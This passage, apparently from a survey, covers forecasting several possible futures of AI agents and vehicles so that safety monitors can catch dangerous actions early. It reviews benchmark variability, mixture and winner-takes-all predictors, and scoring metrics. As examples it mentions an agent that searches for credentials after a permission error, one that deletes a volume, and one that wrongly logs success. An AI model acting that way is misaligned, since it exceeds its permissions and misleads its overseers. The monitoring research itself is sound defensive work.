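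Newer models still pass a task in one run and fail it in another. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, between 27.3% and 42.4% of tasks had both passes and failures across five runs, depending on the model. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes, 21 were on tasks it failed in at least one other run.

However, five runs give only a rough result for any one task. When Sediqin and colleagues drew 50 of the 87 tasks and ran Sonnet on them again, 23 (46.0%) changed band, whereas the 25.3% rate in the full set would predict about 13. This may be partly because a small sample can easily miss a minority outcome. A mode with a 10% chance of occurring in each run is absent from five runs 59% of the time.

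Pooling different tasks creates the opposite error, because easy and hard tasks form two clusters even if every task always turns out the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues report figures that separate differences between tasks from differences between runs of the same task. One of their agents resolved an issue in 34.4% of single attempts. With five attempts per issue, it resolved 52.9% of the issues at least once and 15.5% every time. If the outcome of each issue were fixed in advance, all three numbers would be 34.4%. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance, the agent would resolve 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. The measured figures fall between these two cases, and the difference between 52.9% and 15.5% means that about 37% of issues had mixed outcomes over five runs.

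A mix of passes and failures does not necessarily mean that the agent has two modes of behavior. In one run of the expense task, Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly everything right but dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20, and under strict scoring that error alone failed the task. A near-identical run with the right date could have passed. Runs that all pass may also differ in behavior, for example if one took a forbidden shortcut. Counts of flaky tasks are a good way to choose states for closer study, but the runs have to be clustered by what the agent did.

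### Where the paths part

Scores also varied widely on a SaaS-Bench personnel task, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts from the same initial state. Shi and colleagues attribute this kind of variation to early decisions whose effects compound, such as which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous field, or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar control may not have enough steps left to recover.

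A wrong turn can also look like progress. Another task required a customer record in a company's name. Opus 4.6 also entered a contact person's name, so the accounting software created a record for the person instead. At step 259 of 398, the agent logged success. It then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record. A later balance report showed both names and the expected amount, and the agent took this as confirmation. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake. Six of the nine models that tried the task failed to create the company record.

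These are explanations after the fact, since Shi and colleagues did not restart agents on either side of a decision to measure how much it changed the outcome. Lining up existing runs takes less compute than restarting agents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) matches successful and failed runs of web agents wherever they visit the same state, and defines the bifurcation point as the last state they share. This matching assumes that the future depends only on the current state of the website. That is doubtful for a language-model agent, because two runs can reach the same page with different conversation histories.

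Restarts provide a more direct test. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt intermediate states from 107 failed runs of two coding agents and estimated the probability of success from each step. They then asked four language-model judges to mark the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the judges' labels, the probability of success did not drop at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Restarting at the step identified by the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge had marked lowered it slightly. A monitor that waits for an apparent mistake may therefore act at the wrong step.

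The same idea works at the level of single tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each token position in one response to a question, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and had the model finish the response 30 times from each. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities to get the distribution of final answers at that position. They then used a statistical test for change points to look for sudden shifts in this distribution along the text.

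In one example, answering the question required identifying an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia," for Mia Sara, and after that nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer. Some forks came at tokens that seemed unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis in an arithmetic problem.

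Bigelow and colleagues studied 30 questions for each of seven tasks, and many had no forks. The share with at least one change point ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names, with 7% for short stories and 43% for a general-knowledge test. The method also uses about a million tokens for each answer they analyzed. An agent whose every continuation involves dozens of tool calls would need far more, so restarting from whole steps is the practical version.

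Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of a coding agent on the same issue often differ within the first few percent of their tokens. But the first different token may only change the wording, as when one run opens with "Let me look" and the other with "I'll check." That token is the earliest point where the agent's futures could diverge, and only restarts can show whether they diverge there.

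### Narrowing, and when to look

As a model writes, it usually has fewer and fewer plausible ways to continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a branching factor,

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the output and $N$ is its length in tokens. A value of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone rolling a fair three-sided die. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall. At the start of an answer the drop could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2.

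The branching factor also tended to fall as the output got longer, in models with and without alignment training, and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then fell again. They concluded that the text a model has already generated narrows its options, and that unexpected text widens them again.

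For agents, the unexpected text is often a tool's reply. In a small one-step test, Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partial plan and a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher after a message that invalidated part of the plan than after a message that all was going as expected. The difference was smaller in heavily aligned models.

A step with a low branching factor can still contain a dangerous fork, because the branching factor counts ways of continuing the text regardless of their consequences. Suppose a 200-token step contains one 50/50 choice between asking for access and deleting a volume, and every other token is certain. Its branching factor is $\exp(\ln 2 / 200)$, or about 1.003, so the step looks almost deterministic.

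Yang and colleagues cut off a model's answers at the 25th or the 200th token and let it write new endings. Accuracy fell, especially after the later cut, which they offer as more evidence that models commit to a path. The result is hard to interpret because, by the formula for $V_k$ above, new endings should on average be as accurate as the old ones if the model and settings are the same and nobody selected the original answers. A drop suggests that one of these conditions failed. The experiments with random tokens and unexpected messages are better evidence for narrowing.

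If agents narrow their options between surprises, a monitor should forecast at the start of a job, when the agent forms its plan, whenever a tool returns something unexpected, and before any irreversible action. A forecast made late in a step will be more accurate, since few futures remain, but by then the agent may already have chosen the dangerous one. In the permission-error example, the monitor should forecast when the error arrives, because the chance of a credential search is still 10% then and rises to 90% one sentence later. This schedule is an inference from experiments on text and on failed runs, none of which tested a monitor that follows it.

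### Spread that does not come from the agent's choices

Repeated runs of many tasks are similar. Doubao's three scores of 0.10 suggest that it failed the same way each time, and the median task in the Sonnet runs varied little. In such cases, a monitor may need only a forecast with one mode. Robotics researchers similarly disagree about how multimodal their data are. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that runs of the same task tended to contain similar types of action in a different order. Some of the apparent divergence between runs is therefore only a difference in order, which matters only if the order affects safety, as it does when an agent deletes files before backing them up.

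Some of the spread between runs comes from ambiguous instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote unclear task descriptions to spell out what counted as success. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The rewrites drew on the scripts that grade the tasks, so they may have made the tasks easier as well as clearer. GPT-5's single-run success rate also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%, but the three-run rate rose proportionally more, so its successes became more repeatable too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, while Kimi 2.5 gained little in three-run success.

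The environment also contributes to differences between runs. Cosmetic changes to the desktop cut Claude's three-out-of-three rate from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's rate fell by a statistically insignificant amount, and Kimi's stayed about the same. Setting the temperature to zero and using a server setup designed to give repeatable results made two of three smaller agents more consistent and one less so. If every task had a fixed outcome, each agent's three-out-of-three rate would equal its single-run success rate, but for all three agents it was still lower.

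To separate these sources, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one at a time and compared the same tasks before and after. A team can do the same with its own agent, starting from a frozen state. If the clusters merge once the instruction is clear, the agent was choosing between two readings of the request, and it would do better to ask which one the user meant. If the clusters appear only when the desktop or a tool's reply changes, a test from one frozen state will miss them, so the team should also run the agent from several slightly different copies. Either way, a deployed monitor still has to forecast every cluster, because users write ambiguous requests and screens change.

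## Building a predictor that keeps different futures apart

To forecast every cluster, a predictor needs an output that can represent several futures and a training loss that keeps them apart. The loss is harder to get right because each recorded situation comes with only one future. Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, note that a dataset is very unlikely to contain the same detailed input twice. The network therefore has to use examples from many similar junctions to learn that a junction has several exits.

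Multiple futures are easier to collect for software agents, because a developer can restart an agent from a saved state and record dozens of futures for a single input. But reruns cost money, and most logs of real use will still contain only one future per situation.

### Mixture density networks

The oldest option is the mixture density network, which Bishop proposed in the 1994 report on robot arms. For each input $x$, the network outputs several bell curves, each with a center $\mu_k$, a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$. The weights add up to one, and the forecast is the weighted sum

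$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(y\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

Training minimizes $-\log p(y\mid x)$, so the loss is low when the mixture assigns high density to what happened. For the car that swerves into a bicycle lane in 10% of cases, the ideal mixture has a narrow peak in the car's own lane with weight 0.9 and another 4 meters to the right with weight 0.1. A monitor could read the risk of a swerve directly from the weights.

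Training often falls short of this ideal. Each outcome pulls every curve toward itself, and a curve's share of the pull is its share of the density at that point:

$$r_k=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(y\mid\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}.$$

Suppose half of drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 meters to the left and half pass 1.5 meters to the right. Two equally weighted curves start at −0.1 and +0.1 meters, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 meters. A driver who passes on the right gives the right-hand curve 53% of the pull and the left-hand curve 47%. Averaged over drivers on both sides, the right-hand curve's center stays at +0.1 meters. With a standard deviation of 0.2 meters, the right-hand curve would get over 99.9% of the pull from drivers on the right and jump to their real path. Two wide curves can therefore stay almost on top of each other for a long time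 and act as a single curve.

Training also becomes numerically unstable when the output has many dimensions. Makansi and colleagues trained the centers first, then the spreads, and then everything together, but their mixture density networks still suffered from mode collapse.

### A fixed menu of futures

The predicted paths cannot collapse into one if the designer fixes them in advance and the network only assigns probabilities. Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019) built such a set of paths for cars in *CoverNet*. They sampled 20,000 recorded paths and repeatedly added to the set the path that came within a chosen distance of the most paths not yet covered. Fewer than 2,000 paths were enough to give every sampled six-second path a match that stayed within 2 meters of it throughout.

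The network gives each entry a score $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp f_k}{\sum_i \exp f_i}.$$

The training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_k$, where $k$ is the entry closest to the path the car actually took. At the optimum, each entry's probability equals how often that entry is the closest. If 10% of cars make a turn, the entries that resemble that turn therefore share a total probability of 10%.

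The greedy procedure leaves a maneuver off the menu if nobody recorded it, and the network then assigns that maneuver's probability to the nearest entry. Phan-Minh and colleagues also tried generating the menu from a simple model of steering and acceleration, starting from the car's current speed. The resulting menu can include motions absent from the recordings and leaves out physically impossible ones.

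Adding more candidate paths to the menu does not always help. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) compared menus of different sizes on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. With 946 entries, the five ranked most likely all failed to match the car's path to within 2 meters in 78% of cases. This miss rate fell to 71% with 2,339 entries but rose to 80% with 9,909, perhaps because there were then too few training examples per entry.

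The same paper tested losses that give some credit to near misses, unlike plain cross-entropy, which penalizes the second-closest entry as heavily as the farthest one. All of them made the forecasts worse. On Argoverse, another driving dataset, one version that gave credit within 2 meters raised the miss rate from 38% to 44% and shrank the average distance between predicted paths from 1.34 to 1.05. This is probably because the network bunched its probability on neighboring entries, a mild form of mode collapse.

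As a compromise, the network can choose an entry and then adjust it. With the same 682 entries on Argoverse, adjustment cut the miss rate from 41% to 32%. *Recall to Predict* (2026) builds on this idea by retrieving motions from a stored bank and learning small corrections to them. It trains with a winner-takes-all loss to avoid mode-averaging.

For software agents, a menu may be the natural choice. Its entries can be the labels used to cluster repeated runs, such as "asked for access" and "deleted something," or the simplified states in Wang and Wei's monitor. The menu should also include "something else," since agents do things nobody thought to list.

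### Several hypotheses, one winner

A network can also learn the paths themselves. Cui and colleagues' single-output predictor blended a right turn with going straight. They also tested several ways to train a network with multiple outputs. They collected 240 hours of driving data in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, which gave 7.8 million examples after they removed stationary road users. The network receives an overhead picture of a road user's surroundings and the road user's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It outputs up to four six-second paths, called hypotheses, with a probability for each.

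The loss for a single path, $L(\tau,\hat\tau_m)$, is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. An obvious way to extend it to several paths is the expected displacement:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{expected}}=\sum_m p_m\,L(\tau,\hat\tau_m).$$

This loss does not reward the network for outputting different paths. For a given input, the expected loss is $\sum_m p_m\,E[L(\tau,\hat\tau_m)]$, a weighted average of the expected errors of the individual paths. A weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged, so the network minimizes the loss by finding the best single path and either giving it all the probability or repeating it in every output.

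Cui and colleagues describe such predictions as the mean of the possible paths, but they measure error by unsquared distance, so the single path with the lowest expected error is closer to a median.

The winner-takes-all loss instead corrects only the path closest to what happened, with index $m^*$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{WTA}}=-\log p_{m^*}+\alpha\,L(\tau,\hat\tau_{m^*}).$$

The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and Cui and colleagues set it to 1. At the obstacle, a network with one path on each side has a distance error of zero, while the expected displacement cannot fall below 1.5 meters. The losing paths stay where they are, so each can specialize in its own maneuver. The logarithm trains all the probabilities, and at the optimum each equals the fraction of the time its path wins.

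The average errors after six seconds, in meters, were as follows.

| Training method | 1 path | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 4.14 | | | |
| Expected displacement | | 4.17 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| Mixture density network | | 4.18 | 3.31 | 2.91 |
| Winner-takes-all | | 2.72 | 2.31 | 2.51 |

The scoring rule favors predictors with several paths. Cui and colleagues discarded every path with a probability below 0.2 and then counted the error of the closest remaining one, so a three-path predictor could have three guesses. They argued that scoring only the most probable path would favor single-path predictors, which are trained for that. The 2.31-meter error therefore doesn't measure how well a planner would do by picking one path in advance. Still, the expected-displacement predictor was scored the same way and improved by only a centimeter, so its extra paths must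 have been near-copies or had probabilities below 0.2.

The cutoff is a bigger problem for a monitor than the extra guesses. It removes any path with a 10% chance before scoring, so these results do not show how well any of the predictors handle unlikely maneuvers.

About 95% of the test cases were road users going roughly straight, so the average errors mostly reflect them. A model trained winner-takes-all to predict three paths had an error of 2.18 meters for going straight, 4.18 for left turns and 5.42 for right turns. The turn errors were higher partly because training could choose the wrong winner. If a car went straight but ended up closer to a predicted right turn than to a predicted straight path, training corrected the right-turn path. Choosing the winner by direction of travel lowered the right-turn error to 5.17 meters and raised the straight-ahead error by only 0.03.

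Adding a fourth path increased the average error. At an intersection, Cui and colleagues saw the straight-ahead path split into a fast version and a slow one. The scoring rule may explain some of the increase, since splitting a path also splits its probability and can push both versions below the cutoff.

### Idle hypotheses and misleading probabilities

Winner-takes-all training depends heavily on where the hypotheses start. Makansi and colleagues illustrate this with eight hypotheses and three possible outcomes. One hypothesis settles on the third outcome, and another settles halfway between the first two, which is mode-averaging again. The remaining six never win, so they never move.

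Many designers therefore train with far more hypotheses than they need, usually 64, and pick a few afterward. This improves coverage but makes the probabilities hard to use. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that winner-takes-all training behaves much like K-means, a standard clustering method. With Gaussian errors, the best position for each hypothesis is the mean of the outcomes it wins. When there are more hypotheses than modes, the extra ones split a single mode.

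Suppose cars turn right 60% of the time and go straight 40% of the time. If a predictor splits the right turn evenly over 30 hypotheses and going straight evenly over four, each right-turn hypothesis gets 2% and each straight one gets 10%. The four most probable hypotheses are then all for going straight, although a right turn is more likely.

The effect was large in Wu and colleagues' tests. They reduced 64 paths predicted by Wayformer, a widely used predictor, to five on the nuScenes driving dataset. When they kept the five most probable paths, the closest one ended 8.29 meters from the car's true position on average. When they grouped paths with nearby end points and averaged each group, that distance was 3.05 meters.

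Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that their network's probabilities closely matched how often each path was the closest one. The two findings are compatible. In the example, 2% is the correct chance that one particular right-turn path will be the closest, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of a right turn. A monitor can recover that chance by adding up all 30 probabilities, if it does this before discarding any paths. It can estimate the chance of a violation in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of every hypothesis that breaks the rule.

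Grouping is risky when a group spans two real maneuvers, because the group's average matches neither. On the larger Waymo Open Motion Dataset, grouping cut Wayformer's end-point error from 10.99 to 4.97 meters, but the share of cases where no predicted path came close enough to the actual one rose from 70% to 76%. This could happen if the averages were near several real paths but matched none.

Wu and colleagues also tried retraining only the paths' probabilities, leaving the paths themselves unchanged. They divided the credit among the paths using the shares $r_k$ from mixture density networks, instead of giving it all to one path. With the five most probable paths, Wayformer's error on nuScenes fell from 8.29 to 5.70 meters. On Waymo it fell only from 10.99 to 10.37 meters, and misses again became more common.

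### Letting the losers learn at first

Several variants of winner-takes-all are designed to make use of the idle hypotheses. The relaxed version slightly corrects every losing hypothesis toward each outcome, so the unused ones drift to the middle and form a false mode there, where they would predict a collision in the obstacle example.

Makansi and colleagues proposed an evolving version, which starts by correcting all the hypotheses, then corrects fewer and fewer of the closest ones until only the winner remains. This releases the hypotheses from the middle in stages and leaves far fewer unused, although a few can still get stuck.

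Xu, Letzelter and colleagues (2024), in *Annealed Winner-Takes-All for Motion Forecasting*, make the change gradual. If hypothesis $k$ has error $\ell_k$, it receives this share of the correction:

$$q_k=\frac{\exp(-\ell_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-\ell_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ starts high and falls during training. If the hypotheses are again at −0.1 and +0.1 meters and a driver passes at +1.5, their errors are 1.6 and 1.4 meters. The closer hypothesis gets 50.5% of the correction at a temperature of 10 and 88% at 0.1, and its share approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. All the hypotheses therefore begin close to the average and separate as the temperature drops. Xu and colleagues saw the training error of one predictor fall suddenly around the twelfth pass through the data. Annealing theory predicts such a drop when the number of distinct hypotheses changes.

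They also tested the method on MTR, another common predictor, using Argoverse 2, the successor to Argoverse. A prediction counted as a miss if none of its six final paths ended within 2 meters of the true endpoint. Plain winner-takes-all with six hypotheses missed in 56% of cases. Training 64 hypotheses and keeping six lowered the miss rate to 30%, and annealing with only six hypotheses lowered it to 19%.

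The gains depend on the predictor and the details of the method. For Wayformer, annealing lowered the miss rate only from 24% to 22%. On MTR, the evolving version had a miss rate of 20%, almost as low as with annealing. Lowering the temperature in equal steps instead of equal proportions raised MTR's miss rate to 52%.

Annealing also did not improve MTR's confidence in the right path. Xu and colleagues report a combined score that adds $(1-p)^2$ to the end-point error, where $p$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the closest path. Subtracting the end-point error leaves an average penalty of 0.62 with annealing, compared with 0.44 when 64 hypotheses are cut to six. Equal probabilities for all six paths would give 0.69. The annealed predictor finds better paths, but its probabilities give little indication of which one the car will take.

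### Predicting one mode after another

Most predictors output all their paths at once, so nothing directly stops two paths from being the same. *ModeSeq* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has the network produce one path at a time, with each new path depending on those already produced. Under its early-match-take-all rule, training rewards the earliest path that comes close enough to what happened, even if a later one is closer. Training lowers the confidence of any later match, which pushes the network to use that place in the sequence for a different future. If no path is close enough, training rewards the closest one, as usual.

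On the Waymo data, the one-at-a-time design alone cut the miss rate from 15.4% to 15.0%, and adding the early-match rule cut it to 14.6%. Both changes also improved mean average precision, which rose from 0.405 to 0.420 in total. This score penalizes confident paths that turn out wrong and duplicates of the right one. The early-match rule slightly reduced accuracy, increasing the average error of the closest path by about 1.4 centimeters.

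Speed was a bigger drawback, since predicting six paths took 143 milliseconds, about twice as long as with a comparable predictor called QCNet. But a network trained to predict six paths could predict up to 24, and its errors kept falling as it added more. A monitor could therefore generate more futures when a situation seems to have unusually many possible outcomes.

The May 2026 successor, *Mode-as-Sequence*, removes most of the delay, cutting the average time to about 48 milliseconds per scene. Zhou and colleagues compute all the paths in one pass but block each from using information about later ones, which preserves the order. They also add a penalty whenever a wrong path's confidence comes within 0.1 of the winner's or exceeds it.

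The successor can also predict joint futures, where each mode contains the paths of several road users, such as one car yielding while the other goes. Combining separate forecasts quickly produces too many possibilities, because six paths for each of eight road users make about 1.7 million combinations, many of which include collisions. On the 2025 Waymo interaction benchmark, the successor ranked first with a mean average precision of 0.295, against 0.266 for the next best method. It missed the joint future in 38% of cases overall and in 49% of those involving cyclists.

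The confidence values only rank the futures, so a monitor would have to convert them into probabilities before comparing them with an alarm threshold.

### Sampling from a generative model

A generative model turns random numbers into a path, and new random numbers give a new path, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of outputs. One type, the normalizing flow, draws its random numbers from a bell curve and passes them through a learned function that can also run in reverse. Running it in reverse gives the exact probability density of any path, so designers can train the flow by maximum likelihood. In principle, the flow can represent any number of modes along with their probabilities.

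In *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, Ma, Inala and colleagues (2021) found a simple case where a flow's samples missed one of two possible futures. They simulated 1,000 drives through a junction, 900 turning right and 100 going straight, and trained the flow on them until its likelihood stopped improving. They then drew 100 independent samples, none of which went straight.

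The flow must have underweighted the straight route. If it had given that route its true probability of 10%, the chance of missing it in 100 draws would be $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, which makes bad luck a poor explanation. Drawing a few more samples would therefore not have fixed the problem.

The flow's structure probably contributed. In Ma and colleagues' design, each step of the path follows a single bell curve, given the steps before it:

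$$s_t-s_{t-1}=\mu_t+\sigma_t z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a random number and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ depend on the path so far. The forecast began exactly at the entrance to the junction, so one curve had to cover the start of both routes. Later steps can separate the routes only if the first few happen to lean the right way.

*MGF* (2024) argues that a related weakness keeps such models from generating underrepresented patterns. They draw their random numbers from one plain bell curve, and *MGF* proposes drawing from a mixture of bell curves instead.

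Ma and colleagues left the flow as it was and changed how they sampled from it. A second network takes one random draw and produces $K$ sets of inputs for the flow together, so the resulting paths $S_1,\dots,S_K$ are no longer independent. It minimizes

$$-\sum_{k}\log p(S_k)\;-\;\lambda\min_{i\ne j}\lVert S_{i,\text{end}}-S_{j,\text{end}}\rVert^2.$$

The first term favors paths that are likely under the flow. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards distance between the two closest end points. At the junction with $K=2$, two right turns would score badly on distance, and a path into a building would score badly on likelihood. The sampler produced one right turn and one straight path. The straight path had a low density under the flow, but evidently not as low as the alternatives.

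The distance term uses the smallest gap between any two paths because an average can hide duplicates. If nine of ten paths are identical and the tenth ends 100 meters away, the average distance between pairs is 20 meters, which looks diverse, but the smallest is zero. When Ma and colleagues switched to the average on nuScenes, the error of the closest of five paths rose from 2.06 to 4.85 meters. The error rose to 5.95 meters without the distance term and to 8.06 meters without the likelihood term.

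The sampler also improved a stronger flow model on Forking Paths, a dataset in which several people continued the same pedestrian scene in a simulator, so each scene has more than one true future. The average distance from a true future to the nearest of 20 predicted paths fell by a third.

The sampler finds the straight route but does not estimate how likely it is. Returning one path of each kind does not mean each has a 50% chance, and the flow's density understates the probability of the rarer kind. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a large $K$ and then discarding the least likely paths. This is sensible for a planner, but a monitor that did the same would discard the rare futures first.

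Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it over many steps into a path. Zhou and colleagues say these models cover modes better than regression methods do, but consider the repeated steps too slow to run on board a car. A monitor for a software agent may have more time, since a tool call can take seconds.

### Choosing a design

If someone can list the kinds of future that matter, a classifier over that list is the first thing to try. It is easy to train, and it gives each kind its own probability, so it cannot merge two of them. Most monitors for software agents can probably use such a list, because the difference between asking for access and deleting a volume matters much more than the exact wording of the command.

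A mixture density network is worth trying when the forecast is only a few numbers and the safety rule depends on their exact values, as with a car's distance from a curb. The team should train it several times from different starting points and check that its components' centers separate.

For predictors that output whole paths, Wu and colleagues recommend training directly for the number of paths needed, if that number is fixed. In their tests, predicting five paths directly worked about as well as or better than predicting 64 and reducing them to five. But when Xu and colleagues tested MTR, predicting six paths directly with the plain loss worked far worse than predicting 64 and reducing them to six. The two groups used different versions of MTR, which may explain the disagreement. A sensible approach is to train for the required number, check for duplicate paths, and switch to the annealed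 or evolving loss if there are any. Sequential prediction is most useful when the number of plausible futures varies a lot between situations.

A team that already has a generative model can add a diverse sampler without retraining the model, but will need another way to estimate how likely each future is.

Any of these designs can be tested on a state where reruns have already produced different behaviors, such as the permission error. If the predictor returns only failure reports and requests for access, it has missed the credential search, the behavior the monitor most needs to catch.

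## Scoring a predictor of several futures

A team can check by hand whether a predictor missed the credential search after one permission error. To compare predictors over thousands of recorded cases, it needs a score, and different common scores can rank the same predictors in opposite orders.

### The common scores

Suppose a predictor outputs $K$ paths for a car. Path $k$ has probability $p_k$ and puts the car at $\hat y_{k,t}$ at time $t$, and the car's actual position is $y_t$. The simplest score is the distance between the most probable path and the real one. The average distance over all time steps is the average displacement error (ADE), and the distance at the last step is the final displacement error (FDE). Some researchers use the root-mean-square error instead, which gives large misses more weight.

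Scores of this kind ignore every path but one. In *MultiXNet* (2020), a predictor with several modes did about as well as a single-path version when only its most probable path counted. Its advantage appeared when the closest path counted. Most benchmarks now use the closest path:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_k \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_{k,t}-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_k\lVert\hat y_{k,T}-y_T\rVert.$$

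*FlowATC* (2026), which predicts aircraft paths, explains that an aircraft may turn, continue or enter a holding pattern, and that its past positions don't show which it will do. A score designed for a single forecast would penalize a predictor for spreading its samples over these options, even if one sample was nearly right.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the closest predicted path ends too far from the true endpoint, often defined as more than 2 meters. Like minADE and minFDE, it ignores the probabilities. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), $-\log p(y\mid x)$, includes them. It is the loss used to train a mixture density network, computed on new cases.

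A calibration score compares stated probabilities with frequencies. To compute it for one mode, sort the $N$ forecasts into bins by the probability they gave that mode. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ forecasts with an average stated probability of $\bar p_b$, and the mode happened in a fraction $f_b$ of them, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b-\bar p_b\rvert.$$

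### Three predictors at one junction

At a hypothetical junction, 90% of cars turn and 10% go straight, and nothing about how a car approaches shows which it will do. Six seconds later, all the cars that turned are at one point, and all those that went straight are at another point 30 meters away.

The first predictor outputs the mean end point, which is 3 meters from where the turning cars end and 27 meters from where the cars going straight end. It puts the best-fitting bell curve around that point, with a standard deviation of 9 meters. The second predictor outputs only the turn's end point, and the third outputs both end points with the correct probabilities. These two predictors put a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter around each end point they output. For the calibration score, a car counts as going straight if it ends closer to the straight-ahead end point.

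| Score (lower is better) | Mean | Turn only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable path, average FDE | 5.4 m | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Most probable path, root-mean-square FDE | 9.0 m | 9.5 m | 9.5 m |
| minFDE | 5.4 m | 3.0 m | 0 m |
| Miss rate at 2 m | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| NLL | 3.6 | 45.9 | 1.2 |
| Calibration error for "straight" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |

The third predictor wins on the last four scores. On the average error of the most probable path, it only ties with the turn-only predictor, because its second path doesn't count. If learning two paths leaves its turn off by half a meter, its average error rises to about 3.45 meters and it loses to the turn-only predictor, which never forecasts going straight. On the root-mean-square version of this error, predicting the mean scores best, even though no car ends up there.

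The turn-only predictor has by far the worst likelihood score. It is exactly right for nine cars in ten, but it assigns such low density to the tenth car's position that this one case adds about 451 to its loss.

The closest-path score (minFDE) ranks the best predictor first here because going straight is fairly common. If the minority is rarer, minFDE can also favor a predictor that leaves it out. Suppose that only 1% of cars go straight, that turning cars vary in speed, and that a predictor has two paths. If it uses both for turns, one fast and one slow, it might come within 0.6 meters of the turning cars and miss the cars going straight by 30 meters, for an average error of 0.89 meters. If it instead uses one path for each maneuver and comes within 1 meter of every car, its average error is 1 meter, which is a worse score.

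### Extra guesses and weak penalties

Closest-path scores also improve with the number of guesses. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that minADE and minFDE become more biased as $K$ grows, because enough samples can make the error deceptively low. At the junction, 16 guesses spaced 2 meters apart on the line between the end points would have a minFDE and a miss rate of zero, but no car ends up at 14 of them. A monitor that flagged any bad path among them would produce constant false alarms. Reporting the score for several values of $K$, as *FlowATC* does with 1, 5 and 20, at least shows how much of the accuracy comes from extra guesses.

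Some benchmarks add a penalty for giving the closest path a low probability. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses the same $(1-p)^2$ term as Xu and colleagues, known as a Brier penalty. This penalty is too weak for a monitor. If the third predictor gave going straight a 1% chance instead of the correct 10%, its average penalty would rise from 0.090 to 0.098. The rest of the score is in meters, so understating the risk tenfold adds the same amount to the score as 8 millimeters of position error.

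A logarithmic penalty is harsher, but *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a version that caps it at the penalty for some chosen probability, such as 5%. With that cap, a predictor that gave the actual future a 0.01% chance is penalized no more than one that gave it 4%. Dangerous futures often have probabilities in this range.

### Diversity and caution

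In *DiPA*, Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues (2022) argue that predictors need both kinds of score because the two encourage opposite strategies. Closest-path scores favor diverse predictions, since a wrong path adds no penalty. Likelihood and the root-mean-square error of the most probable path favor cautious predictions near the mean, where a wrong guess about the mode is penalized less.

The junction example supports this argument for root-mean-square error, because the mean beats even a predictor with the correct probabilities. For likelihood, whether the argument holds depends on how inaccurate the probabilities are. With the correct probabilities, the two-path predictor scores 1.2, much better than the mean's 3.6 (lower is better). If it gave going straight a 99% chance, it would score 5.1, which is worse than the mean.

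Knittel and colleagues tested the trade-off on recordings from two US highways by training one five-path predictor in several ways. Training on plain likelihood gave a miss rate of 32% and an NLL of 2.60 at five seconds. Correcting only the closest path cut the miss rate to 5% but raised the NLL to 2.86. Their method gives half the correction to the closest path and divides the other half among all five, according to how well each path's bell curve fits what happened. It gave a miss rate of 7% and an NLL of 2.61, close to the best on both scores. The trade-off largely disappeared on a second dataset, which includes intersections and roundabouts. There, closest-path training had a better NLL at three seconds than likelihood training (0.73 against 0.95).

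They also scored the same highway paths with a different set of probabilities, trained only to reduce position error. The closest-path scores could not change, and the error of the most probable path fell by 4 centimeters. A team that looked only at distances would have preferred these probabilities, even though the NLL at five seconds rose from 2.61 to 17.52.

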